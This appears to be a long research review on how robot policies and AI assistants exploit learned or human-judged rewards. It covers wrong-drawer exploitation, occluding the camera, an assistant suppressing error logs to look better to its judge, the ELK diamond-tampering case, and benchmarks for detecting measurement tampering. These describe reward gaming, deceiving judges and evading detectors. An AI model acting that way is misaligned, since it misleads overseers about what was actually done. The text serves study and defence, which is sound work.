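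The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can sort the attempts automatically, and on a physical robot a person can sort them by watching the videos. In the real drawer trials, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, while the average for all attempts was 0.10, so the check would have predicted the same problem from real images.

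The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and seven of those predictions were made before training. This is good evidence for the rule, although all nine studies used the drawer or the cubes. The check also covers only failures that somebody has thought to define. The person sorting the attempts could add a class for "in line with the camera", but only if they suspected that this might happen. The check also can't cover a failure that the starting policy never shows, because there is no average score to compare.

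A positive result means that the reward has to change, because stopping training earlier only makes the rise in wrong-object failures smaller. With the second starting policy, these failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 at the end. The researchers also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. This made the reward worse, because wrong-object failures then usually scored higher than successes.

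### Putting the other objects back

The repair that worked removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames. It moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its initial position and leaves the robot and the named object as they were. It then re-renders the frames, and Robometer scores them with the usual instruction. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show both drawers closed.

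On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. The average over all attempts was 0.27, so the check no longer predicted a problem.

| Task | Result with Robometer | Result with the re-rendered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawer | Success +10.2 points, wrong-object failures +10.9 | Success +14.1 points, wrong-object failures +1.9 |
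| Simulated cubes, target in first position | Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% | Wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to 0%, success rose from 19% to 82% |
| Physical drawer | 17.5% success, 24.2% wrong-object failures | 18.3% success, 10.8% wrong-object failures |

On the simulated drawer task, the re-rendered reward worked as well as the completion signal. When the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything back, the robot exploited the reward as before, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, lowered the number of successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the original 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer.

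The re-rendered reward needs no examples labelled as successes or failures, but it needs the simulator's state. A physical camera cannot show how the scene would have looked if the upper drawer had not moved. The policies in the physical trials had all trained in simulation, so those trials do not show that the repair can work on a robot that trains in the real world.

A trainer who can read the state could instead reward the robot for the position of the middle drawer, without using pictures. The repair is more useful when success is hard to define from the state but it is clear which objects the instruction names. It may fail when the robot has to move something else first. For example, if a chair blocks a cupboard, the program would put the chair back in front of the open door.

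Luo and colleagues also tried multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier trained on the simulator's record of success. From the second starting policy, this raised success by 7.1 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 4.4 points compared with Robometer alone. But the classifier did equally well without Robometer, so the visual reward model added no measurable benefit.

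The main experiments cover two tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward. Both scenes contain a tempting wrong object, and the starting policies often failed. The rule implies that a better starting policy would be less affected. If it succeeded in 85% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%, the average score would be about 0.63. Opening the wrong drawer scores 0.61, which would be below that average, so this failure should become rarer. It is therefore still unknown how often real training meets the conditions for exploitation.

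### Hiding the scene or changing its appearance

Literature searches found no controlled experiment in which a robot policy learned to hide the scene from a visual reward model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the best-known case, in which a robot placed its claw between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. However, people judged that robot's attempts. Agents in small grid worlds have learned to cover their own view, but only where researchers had given them a way to do so.

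Existing reward models seem vulnerable. The 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues includes a test of 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some of the tests show the same attempt from two views, only one of which reveals the outcome. Given the other view, a careful judge would either decline to score the attempt or report that the evidence is insufficient. None of the 27 models signalled that the decisive view was missing.

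The rule from CriticHack suggests that training should make hiding the drawers more common if attempts that hide them score above average, even though a visible success scores much higher. The average attempt in the drawer task scored 0.32, so hiding should become more common if those attempts scored 0.40 and rarer if they scored 0.10. A trainer could estimate their score by covering part of the view in recorded videos and scoring them again. This would not show whether the robot can find a movement that hides the scene, so a full test would also have to train a policy.

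Occlusion can also weaken a reward when the robot does not exploit it. *ROLL* (2020) trained robots to reach a goal shown in an image. Earlier methods computed the reward from a compressed version of the whole image, so the position of the robot's arm affected the reward even when only the object mattered. *ROLL* isolated the object in the image to remove this error, but the method then performed poorly whenever something hid the object, so it also needed a memory trained to cope with hidden objects.

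The arm's effect on the reward is also a fault of appearance, because the score changed with the picture even though the object stayed the same. A less thorough search also found no controlled experiment on how policies exploit appearance. Rocamonde and colleagues showed, by recolouring a humanoid, that appearance can determine whether a policy learns at all, but the humanoid could not change the colours itself.

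A robot can change how a scene looks by moving its arm, casting shadows or leaving objects in unusual positions. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can reach scenes unlike any that a success classifier saw in training, and so be rewarded for false successes. Preventing this completely would require examples of failure from every possible scene. The paper instead has a person label a modest number of scenes during training, so that the classifier can learn from failures it would otherwise reward.

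## Laboratory practice on physical robots, where the true state cannot be read

In the wrong-drawer experiments, a program could count every failure because it read both drawer positions from the simulator. A laboratory that trains a physical robot has no simulator state to read, so it has to measure success by adding instruments, asking a person, training a classifier on pictures of the task, or using a general visual reward model.

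### Instruments and human labels

An instrument can directly measure the quantity that matters. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, by Avi Singh and colleagues, lists earlier projects that tracked liquids with thermal cameras, located objects with motion capture (cameras that track markers) and used accelerometers to determine the state of a door. A scale under a bowl could weigh what a robot has scooped into it. These readings are still observations, and a robot could raise the scale's reading by pressing on it with its gripper. Every new task also needs new instruments, and the robot can't keep learning where nobody has installed them.

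A robot's built-in joint sensors measure the robot but not the object it handles. Singh and colleagues rewarded an arm for bringing its gripper close to a goal position while it held a cloth over a box. The arm moved straight there without draping the cloth. The sensors were accurate, but the reward did not depend on what happened to the cloth.

A person can judge the result by looking at the cloth. In 2019 Singh and colleagues considered it impractical to label every attempt by hand because the algorithms needed too many attempts. Some newer methods need far fewer. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 500 real attempts, 50 for each of five kinds of task in each of two rounds, and labelled each one a success or failure when they reset the robot. In the RoboReward trials described earlier, human rewards also produced better policies than either visual reward model. But if a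 robot needs a reward several times a second, the reward has to be computed automatically.

### Why a fixed classifier stops working

Automatic rewards usually come from a success classifier, a network trained on images of finished and unfinished attempts to output the probability that an image shows success. The reward can be the logarithm of that probability, or 1 whenever the probability passes a threshold.

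Training favours behaviour that produces images the classifier scores highly, including the false successes described earlier, in scenes unlike any in the classifier's training data. If nobody updates the classifier, the policy can keep collecting the false reward.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a remedy known as VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier:

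1. A user supplies examples of successful outcomes, such as pictures of a block at its goal.
2. The robot practises, and the program stores the states it visits.
3. The classifier learns to tell the user's examples from the visited states, all of which count as failures.
4. The policy trains on the new classifier's output, and the process repeats from step 2.

If the policy produces an image that fools the classifier, that image becomes a negative example in the next round and the reward for it falls. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

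Fu and colleagues tested VICE in simulation, where they could measure how far from the goal each policy ended up. The table gives average final distances over five runs for one of two versions of the method, so lower is better:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Exact success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
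| Push a cylinder to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so it made very little progress with the fixed classifier. Its state consisted of joint angles and coordinates, not images, so a learned reward can fail in this way even if its inputs are exact. The distances do not show how often the policies fooled the classifier rather than just receiving too little guidance from it.

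VICE beat the exact success signal on two tasks, although results with the exact signal varied a lot between runs of the four-legged robot. VICE probably did better because its classifier's output rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, while the exact signal comes only at the goal. For the pushing task, Fu and colleagues also used the exact positions of the arm and the object to write a reward that gives exact feedback on progress, and VICE did about as well as that reward. This comparison, which the RoboReward and Robometer experiments lacked, suggests that a learned reward can match an exact one that gives equally frequent feedback. However, VICE had 10,000 examples of success for this one task.

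### When real successes count as failures

VICE labels every visited state a failure, including the states in which the robot has done the task. Suppose a plain classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states. If an outcome makes up a share s of the examples and a share v of the visited states, the most accurate output for it is

s / (s + v)

A failure that never appears among the examples gets an output of 0. When the robot rarely succeeds, v is very small for a success, so the output is close to 1. Once the robot always succeeds, in the same ways as the examples, s equals v and every success gets 1/2. The reward for success has then roughly halved, though it is still higher than the reward for failure.

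The damage is greater when there are several ways to succeed. Suppose a robot can put a book into either of two free slots on a shelf, and 90% of the example pictures show the left one. The robot currently uses the right slot in 60% of its attempts, uses the left in 20%, and fails in the rest. The left slot then scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 and the right slot 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, although both are equally good. A third slot that no example shows would score 0, the same as dropping the book.

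VICE uses a classifier whose formula includes the probability of the policy's actions. In theory, its reward converges to the true probability of success instead of falling to one half. It still learns what success looks like only from the examples, and Singh and colleagues report that it sometimes needs several thousand.

### Asking about the pictures that score highest

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 80 per task by also having a person label some pictures during training. At fixed intervals, the program picks the picture with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question and asks the person whether it shows success. This worked better than the common alternative of asking about the pictures the classifier is least sure of. The aim is to remove false positives, which are found among the high-scoring pictures.

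If the person says yes, the program adds the picture to the success examples. The questions can therefore also repair VICE's side effect, because a picture of a book in the neglected third slot can become an example once somebody confirms it. This works only if the picture scores highly enough for the program to ask about it.

The team tried the two remedies separately and together on a physical arm. Each success rate comes from ten trials:

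| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the steps. Ten successes in ten trials could occur with a true success rate of only about 70%, but the gap between 0% and 100% is far too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because in the team's simulated experiments, which used five training runs per method, the same method often solved a task in some runs and failed in others.

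### Fixed classifiers with a person standing by

Five years later, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used fixed classifiers again, with much better results. In its system, HIL-SERL, an operator steers the robot by hand for about five minutes per task to collect roughly 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure. The team crops the pictures to the relevant area and trains a classifier on them. If the classifier makes false positives or misses successes, they collect more pictures of those cases.

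The robot then gets 20 to 30 human demonstrations and starts to practise. A person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck, often at first and less often later. After an hour and a half of practice, the robot inserted a memory card into a motherboard in 100% of tests, compared with 29% for a policy that only imitated human data. After six hours of training on a different task, fitting a timing belt, it succeeded in 100% of tests, compared with 2% for the imitating policy.

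The classifiers for these tasks typically scored 95–97% on test pictures, but those scores are a poor guide to how well they worked in training. An attempt at inserting the memory card can last 100 steps. If the classifier misread 3% of unfinished steps at random, about 95% of such attempts would contain at least one false positive, and the robot could hardly have learned the task. The classifiers presumably made far fewer errors on the pictures the robot produced.

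The fixed classifiers of 2019 failed on all three tasks, and neither paper isolates why HIL-SERL did better. HIL-SERL used a vision network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and close-up cameras on the robot's wrists. It also drew half of every training batch from demonstrations and human corrections, which probably kept the policy in scenes similar to the classifier's training data. A person watching can also move the arm out of a pose that the classifier mislabels as success before the robot learns to repeat it.

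One of the HIL-SERL team's checks did not depend on the classifier. They ran the motherboard tasks in sequence, and the finished computer started up. A memory card that only looked inserted would probably have failed this test.

Laboratories still use this method. *PAKT* (2026) applied it to four assembly tasks, each with its own classifier, and rewards the robot only if the classifier's predicted probability of success is above 0.85. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) scores attempts with the image representation that a robot policy has already learned. It can set its threshold from successful attempts alone, and then measures false positives on separate failures and near misses. Using separate failures matters because testing a threshold on the failures used to choose it makes it look better than it is.

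### When the lighting changes

A success classifier that has been working may fail when the lighting changes, for example when somebody closes the blinds. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *EvoHIL* on two kinds of robot arm and six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and wiping a table. In their system, a person confirms successes during training, and the classifier learns from these confirmations.

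Every picture without a confirmation becomes a training example of failure, even if the classifier has just rewarded it. Otherwise a false positive could become a training example of success and make further false positives more likely. Without a confirmation, the classifier can give a reward only if its output stays above a high threshold for several pictures in a row. The system accepts an updated classifier only if the classifier does well enough on pictures held back from training.

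This brings back the side effect of VICE in a milder form, because a success that the person overlooks becomes a negative example. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a confirmation for a picture o as

P(confirmed | o) = q(o) × P(success | o)

where q(o) is the chance that the person confirms a real success. If q is the same everywhere, the classifier still ranks pictures correctly. Suppose instead that the person confirms 90% of successes in bright light but only 50% in dim light. A dim picture with an 80% chance of showing success then gets 0.40, and a bright picture with a 50% chance gets 0.45, so the ranking is wrong.

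Because of this bias, the team evaluates its classifier by how well it agrees with the person's confirmations and does not claim to measure true success. After each scene change, the updated classifier recovered that agreement, while the fixed one still agreed poorly with the person.

### General models as the only judge

With a general visual reward model, a laboratory would not have to build a classifier for each task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested this approach with a video-language model as the only source of reward. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provided the reward, training failed mainly through proxy exploitation, where predicted progress was high but the task was not done. SOLE-R1's specialised model usually detected failure, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy for the robot to learn anything.

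All the models missed brief events and misjudged objects only partly visible to the camera. They also gave moderate scores to attempts in which objects were merely close together or lined up.

Besides supplying the reward, a general model can control when the robot moves to the next stage of a task, as it did in the two-stage task that Liang and colleagues used to test Robometer. A false positive there would make the robot practise the second stage with the first unfinished.

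### VLAW's stricter threshold

VLAW aims to improve a general robot policy without thousands of real attempts. It trains a world model, a network that predicts video of what will happen if the robot takes certain actions, and lets the policy practise inside it. The world model acts as a simulator, but it produces only video and stores no object positions that a program could check, so a visual reward model has to judge the results.

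For this, Guo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on their labelled real attempts. When they asked it whether an attempt had succeeded, it said yes too readily. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

| True outcome | Direct yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
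|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 accepted, 7 missed | 10 accepted, 12 missed |
| 18 failures | 8 accepted, 10 rejected | 2 accepted, 16 rejected |

The stricter rule cut the false-positive rate from 44% to 11% but raised the share of missed successes from 32% to 55%. Of the attempts it accepted, 83% were real successes, up from 65%. Youden's index J rose from 0.24 to 0.34, so the stricter rule was somewhat more informative overall. With only 18 failures in the sample, its true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 35%.

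Missed successes do little harm here because the policy learns by imitating accepted attempts, and the world model can always generate more. The team generated 500 attempts per task in each round. If those resembled the hand-labelled sample, the direct answer would accept about 288, including 100 failures, and the stricter rule would accept 150, including 25 failures.

On harder tasks, a larger share of the accepted attempts would be failures. The starting policy drew a circle in only 22% of attempts, so with the same error rates, about 46% of the accepted drawing attempts would be failures even under the stricter rule.

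The world model can also produce false successes. When the team trained it only on expert demonstrations, it showed a success in 11 of 20 clips in which the real robot had failed. After further training on the policy's real attempts, including its failures, this happened in 1 of 20. A reward model cannot catch these errors because the generated video shows a success.

Average success on the physical robot rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only the successful real attempts. The team varied the amount of generated data but did not train a policy with the more lenient rule, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed to the improvement.

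Other evidence on strict thresholds is mixed. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives harmed learning more than missed successes did, and recommended giving a single reward only above a high threshold. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) used a simulator's exact record to measure the effect of missed successes. The policy stayed at about 50% success when trained with a reward model that rarely accepted failures but missed many successes, because most of its good attempts earned no more than its mediocre ones.

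A classifier that recognised most successes produced steady improvement over 200 training steps. In a run of 500 steps, the success rate rose and then collapsed as failures made up a growing share of the attempts accepted as successes. A stricter classifier, which accepts fewer failures but misses more successes, therefore seems most useful when training is long and attempts are easy to collect. Attempts are harder to collect on a physical robot, so a laboratory loses more with each success its classifier misses.

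### Training in simulation first

A laboratory can avoid most of these difficulties by training in a simulator with a state-based reward and then moving the finished policy to the robot. The deployed policy needs cameras but no reward, so it has none to exploit there. VIRAL's teacher and student policies, described earlier, are an example.

Errors in the simulator can still make the policy perform worse on the real robot. HandelBot's piano-playing hand did worse on real keys than on simulated ones, and cloth, cables and loose belts are harder to simulate than piano keys. Faults learned in simulation can also transfer to the real robot. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues trained policies on an image-based reward, and the policies opened the wrong drawer both in simulation and on a real cabinet.

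The problem is larger when the robot has to keep learning. If its gripper wears down or its owner buys a different kind of cupboard, it needs a reward that can be computed where it works, and the simulator's state does not include the positions of the real objects. The laboratory then has to go back to getting the reward from instruments, people and classifiers.

EvoHIL can adapt a policy to new lighting without anybody judging new attempts. It takes recordings of earlier practice, changes the lighting in the images with a separate program, and keeps the recorded actions and rewards. This works only if the program leaves every object where it was. It can't help with a worn gripper, because the recorded actions would now have different results.

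### What laboratory reports leave out

A laboratory report of success shows that one reward was good enough for one task in one room. It is much weaker evidence of how often robots exploit such rewards. Without the true state, nobody can count the false positives that went unnoticed, and the people who evaluate the final policy may view the scene from nearly the same angle as the camera and so miss the same errors.

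Groups also tend to publish the setup that worked. HIL-SERL's instructions mention collecting extra pictures when the classifier makes mistakes, but the final classifier's accuracy does not show how many earlier versions a policy had fooled. Failures appear in print mostly as baselines, like the fixed classifiers of 2018 and 2019, in papers whose authors were proposing a remedy and had no particular reason to make the baseline work.

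Independent repetition helps somewhat. *ReF-HIL* (2026) ran HIL-SERL's public code on a different arm and five new tasks. But it did so to compare HIL-SERL with its own method, which created an incentive to show HIL-SERL performing poorly rather than well.

Laboratories could better estimate the share of false positives, with little effort, by having someone inspect the actual object after each of a random sample of attempts that the classifier accepts late in training. If 100 checks found no false positives, the true share among accepted attempts would probably be below 3%.

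## Studies of human judges who see only what the camera shows

A laboratory can have a person judge each attempt instead of using a success classifier. If that person watches on video, the reward depends on what the camera shows and how the person interprets it. A failed attempt that looks successful to them earns the same reward as a real success.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) first reported the best-known case. OpenAI and DeepMind were testing a way to train agents without a written reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method in full. The agent first acts at random. From time to time, a person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on that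 function while the person continues to compare clips.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices based on video clips, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand from the robot's height and velocities. It produced a backflip too, but they found that backflip much less elegant. A person watching clips can therefore provide a better reward than a hand-written rule based on the state, at least when the goal is easier to recognise than to define.

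In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects fooled the people judging it by placing its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem.

The account, a few sentences and an animation, doesn't report how many attempts ended this way, how many people were fooled, or the success rate before or after the lines appeared. There was also no comparison with a robot trained on the exact positions of the hand and the object. The case shows that a policy can learn to exploit a real person's limited view, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the robot planned to deceive anyone.

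### A model of the judge

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what this kind of training does when the judge sees only part of what happened. In their model, the agent sees the full state. The judge sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of states s behind it. If G(s) is the true return, the judge values the observations at

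judged value of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all s

Given two clips, the judge prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in judged value))

where β measures how consistent the judge is. If β is 1 and one clip looks two points better, the judge picks it 88% of the time. The other 12% does little harm, because these mistakes are random and the trainer can work out the difference in value from the frequencies. A wrong belief does more damage because it shifts the judged value itself.

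The standard method treats the choices as if the judge had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state produces exactly one observation, this method favours the policy with the highest judged value, even with unlimited comparisons. That policy may not have the highest true value.

The two would agree on average if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. A judge who knows that the robot always covers the lens learns nothing from a picture that shows the task as done, so the picture doesn't fool them. In practice, the judge is watching because they don't yet know how the agent behaves.

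### Looking better than it is, and paying to look good

A judge can overestimate or underestimate the value of an attempt. For any policy, the average judged value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation.

If training produces a policy that looks better to the judge than the truly best one but is worth less, the gap between its judged and true value must be larger than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues prove that the judge must therefore overestimate its value more than it does for the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy gains approval by making the judge too optimistic. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up true value to correct the judge's pessimism. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

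Overjustification is the less obvious fault because it leaves the judge better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor reporting on last week's work. Fifteen minutes would be enough for the report, and using the full hour leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

One of their examples shows both faults. A software assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can then install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The judge sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts another point because the judge dislikes having errors hidden.

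If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A judge who considers these equally likely estimates the total at −2. An openly logged failure has a total of −4, so hiding the failure raises the judge's estimate by 2 points but lowers the actual total by 1.

The table follows from the paper's formulas. In the first case, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and the judge assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and the judge assigns a 90% probability to a hidden failure.

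| After installing the driver, the assistant | First case: true value | First case: judged value | Second case: true value | Second case: judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious judge would prevent this, since honest logging looks best to the judge once suspicion exceeds 83%. But in the second case, a suspicious judge causes overjustification. The assistant should stop, but the judge would take a short log as a sign of hidden errors, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail where the judge can see it. This lowers the true value by 3.5 points.

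Lang and colleagues trained agents in this small world and in a similar one, with a program as the judge. The agents changed their behaviour at the levels of suspicion that the theory predicts, except in four settings of the second world. The experiments confirm the calculations but can't show what real people believe when they read a log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people about the quality of the models' answers and programs, which the people had too little time or expertise to check properly. Such limits can give a judge a partial view even when nothing blocks the camera.

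### When the true reward can be recovered

If the trainer knows what the judge could see and what they concluded from it, the trainer can take this into account. For example, if a person approves of the hand in front of the object because they think it is grasping the object, the approval should count in favour of grasping.

This works only if the judge's choices contain enough information. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the true return, apart from an irrelevant constant, unless some other assignment of rewards to states would give every possible observation the same judged value as the true rewards do. They call the part left undetermined the "ambiguity".

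The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, and both versions are worth 11 points. If the judge considers the two equally likely, returns of 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off would give the same average, and so the judge would make the same choices. An agent trained on those returns would always switch off the error messages. Extra comparisons cannot rule this out, because the judge sees the same log in both versions.

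In the other small world, the return can be recovered even though some logs are unclear. The assistant installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work, for a total of 6. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. A log that mentions only Python could therefore mean either outcome, and a judge who finds them equally likely values it at 3.5. The value of Python alone can be worked out from logs with only one explanation, so the trainer can solve

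0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x = 3.5

and find that x, the value of having both, is 6.

When the researchers gave the training program the simulated judge's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, while the standard method found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They also give an example in which a reward consistent with all the judge's choices leads to a worse policy than ignoring the problem would.

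Outside such examples, nobody knows the judge's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. A bigger difficulty is that the model requires people to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, which they don't do.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 extension of this work, replaces sequences of events with features, such as whether a proof is correct. Each feature has a value to the person, and the judged value of an observation is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present.

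Suppose a person cares about whether a block is in the hole and whether the table is scratched. One picture makes them 90% sure of the block and shows no scratch, and they value the picture at 0.90. Another leaves them equally sure of the block but 50% sure of a scratch, and they value that one at 0.65. The block must then be worth 1 and a scratch −0.5. If no picture changed the person's belief about scratches, the trainer could not learn how much the person minds scratches. In general, the person's beliefs have to vary enough across observations to distinguish all the combinations of features that can occur.

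The trainer can use any list of features that translates linearly into the person's own list and fits the person's beliefs. The paper suggests taking such a list from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but it contains no experiment.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a harder case. A diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. In one predicted future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, somebody tampers with the cameras so that the diamond only seems to be there. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds a third, in which somebody replaces the diamond with a fake. If the pictures are the same in all three futures, a person watching them cannot tell the futures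 apart.

To predict what the cameras will show, the system may still have inferred that somebody will tamper with them. Training it to report this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, usually shortened to ELK.

Rewarding the system for correctly saying whether the diamond is there, in cases that people can check, doesn't distinguish a system that reports its own information from one that predicts what a person looking at the pictures would think. In those cases the person's opinion is correct, so both systems would give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when somebody has successfully tampered with the cameras, and people can't label those cases.

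In ELK, information about the reward may exist inside the system, but nobody knows how to read it, whereas in Kosoy's two-button world the agent's observations contained no such information. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. Hibbard's belief-based reward has the same difficulty.

Soon after the report, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that the problem was unsolved in the worst case. ARC could describe, for every training strategy it had thought of, a situation in which the trained system would answer a simple question wrongly despite having the right answer. It left open whether such situations come up in practice. The counterexamples are a reason not to treat any of those strategies as a guarantee, but they aren't evidence that the strategies usually fail.

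### Testing detectors on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four text datasets for scoring detectors on a version of this problem. The detectors' input is code or stories rather than camera images. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't receive in training.

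| Dataset | Question | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a Python list still contain a "Diamond" object after a robber's and a protector's code have run? | The list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed description |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transaction records |
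| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition, which would trigger three changes to it? | Whether the changed text has each of three matching properties |
| Function correctness | Is a short program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests |

In one diamond example, the robber's code swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other code has replaced the functions that report shine and description. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the diamond is still there.

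Every dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which some are fake. This split corresponds to an AI whose behaviour people understand early on but not later. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, or had GPT-4 write it, so no agent learned to tamper in order to earn reward.

A detector's score is the AUROC described earlier, with real positives in place of successes and fake positives in place of failures. A detector that predicted the measurements perfectly but nothing else would score 0.5, because all these examples have the same measurements. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the true answers.

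The technique that did best overall looks for the traces of failed tampering. An agent that tries to fool three cameras may succeed with only two, and the cameras then disagree. The technique has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements from the text.
2. Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate examples whose measurements disagree from trusted examples.
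3. Apply this classifier to examples in which all the measurements are positive, and treat those that resemble the disagreements as suspicious.

The results varied a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | Best techniques compared with simple baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques did better | The paper gives conflicting descriptions |
| Generated stories | Looking for failed tampering did best | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
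| Text properties | Looking for failed tampering did notably better | Below it |
| Function correctness | No technique did better | Well below it |

According to the paper's results section, no technique comes close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, but the summary table lists four that do. The results section also contradicts the concluding discussion, which describes the techniques as almost matching the ceiling on the stories. The finding that the techniques outperform simple baselines is safer to rely on.

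On the stories, some classifiers trained only on trusted examples, which were the easy cases, did worse than chance on the hard ones because they ranked fake positives above real ones. A designer who checked such a classifier only on cases that people understand would not have noticed the failure.

Roger and colleagues think failed tampering left clear traces only in the diamond and story datasets. A program can pass four tests and fail a fifth through an ordinary mistake, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering. Disagreement between a robot's cameras would also be weak evidence if it often happened for reasons other than tampering, such as glare.

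The datasets are also fixed, so no agent could learn to evade the detectors. In the block robot example, suppose a detector rejects 90% of the false "done" pictures that come from covering the lens and 10% of the "done" pictures from pushing. Covering the lens then earns about 0.09 and pushing about 0.53, so the robot no longer has an incentive to cover the lens. But if the detector always misses one way of covering the lens, a policy that finds it earns 0.90 again. An average score on recorded examples can't rule this out. An agent that became good at tampering would also leave fewer failed attempts for the detector to learn from.

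A brief literature search found no later scores on these four datasets, but some may exist. The language models in the 2023 experiments had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models might represent the true answer more clearly, or they might be better at predicting what a person would think, so it's hard to guess whether their scores would be higher or lower.

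### More views, better tools or access to the state

A second camera helps judges when it lets them tell apart events that look the same from the first. A side view would have shown that the hand in front of the object was too far away to hold it, and one solved the same problem in the Stanford students' experiment. But extra views don't expose a convincing fake diamond. As with decoupled feedback, they help little if a single action can spoil most of them. They also take time to watch, so a person judging thousands of clips may not look at them properly.

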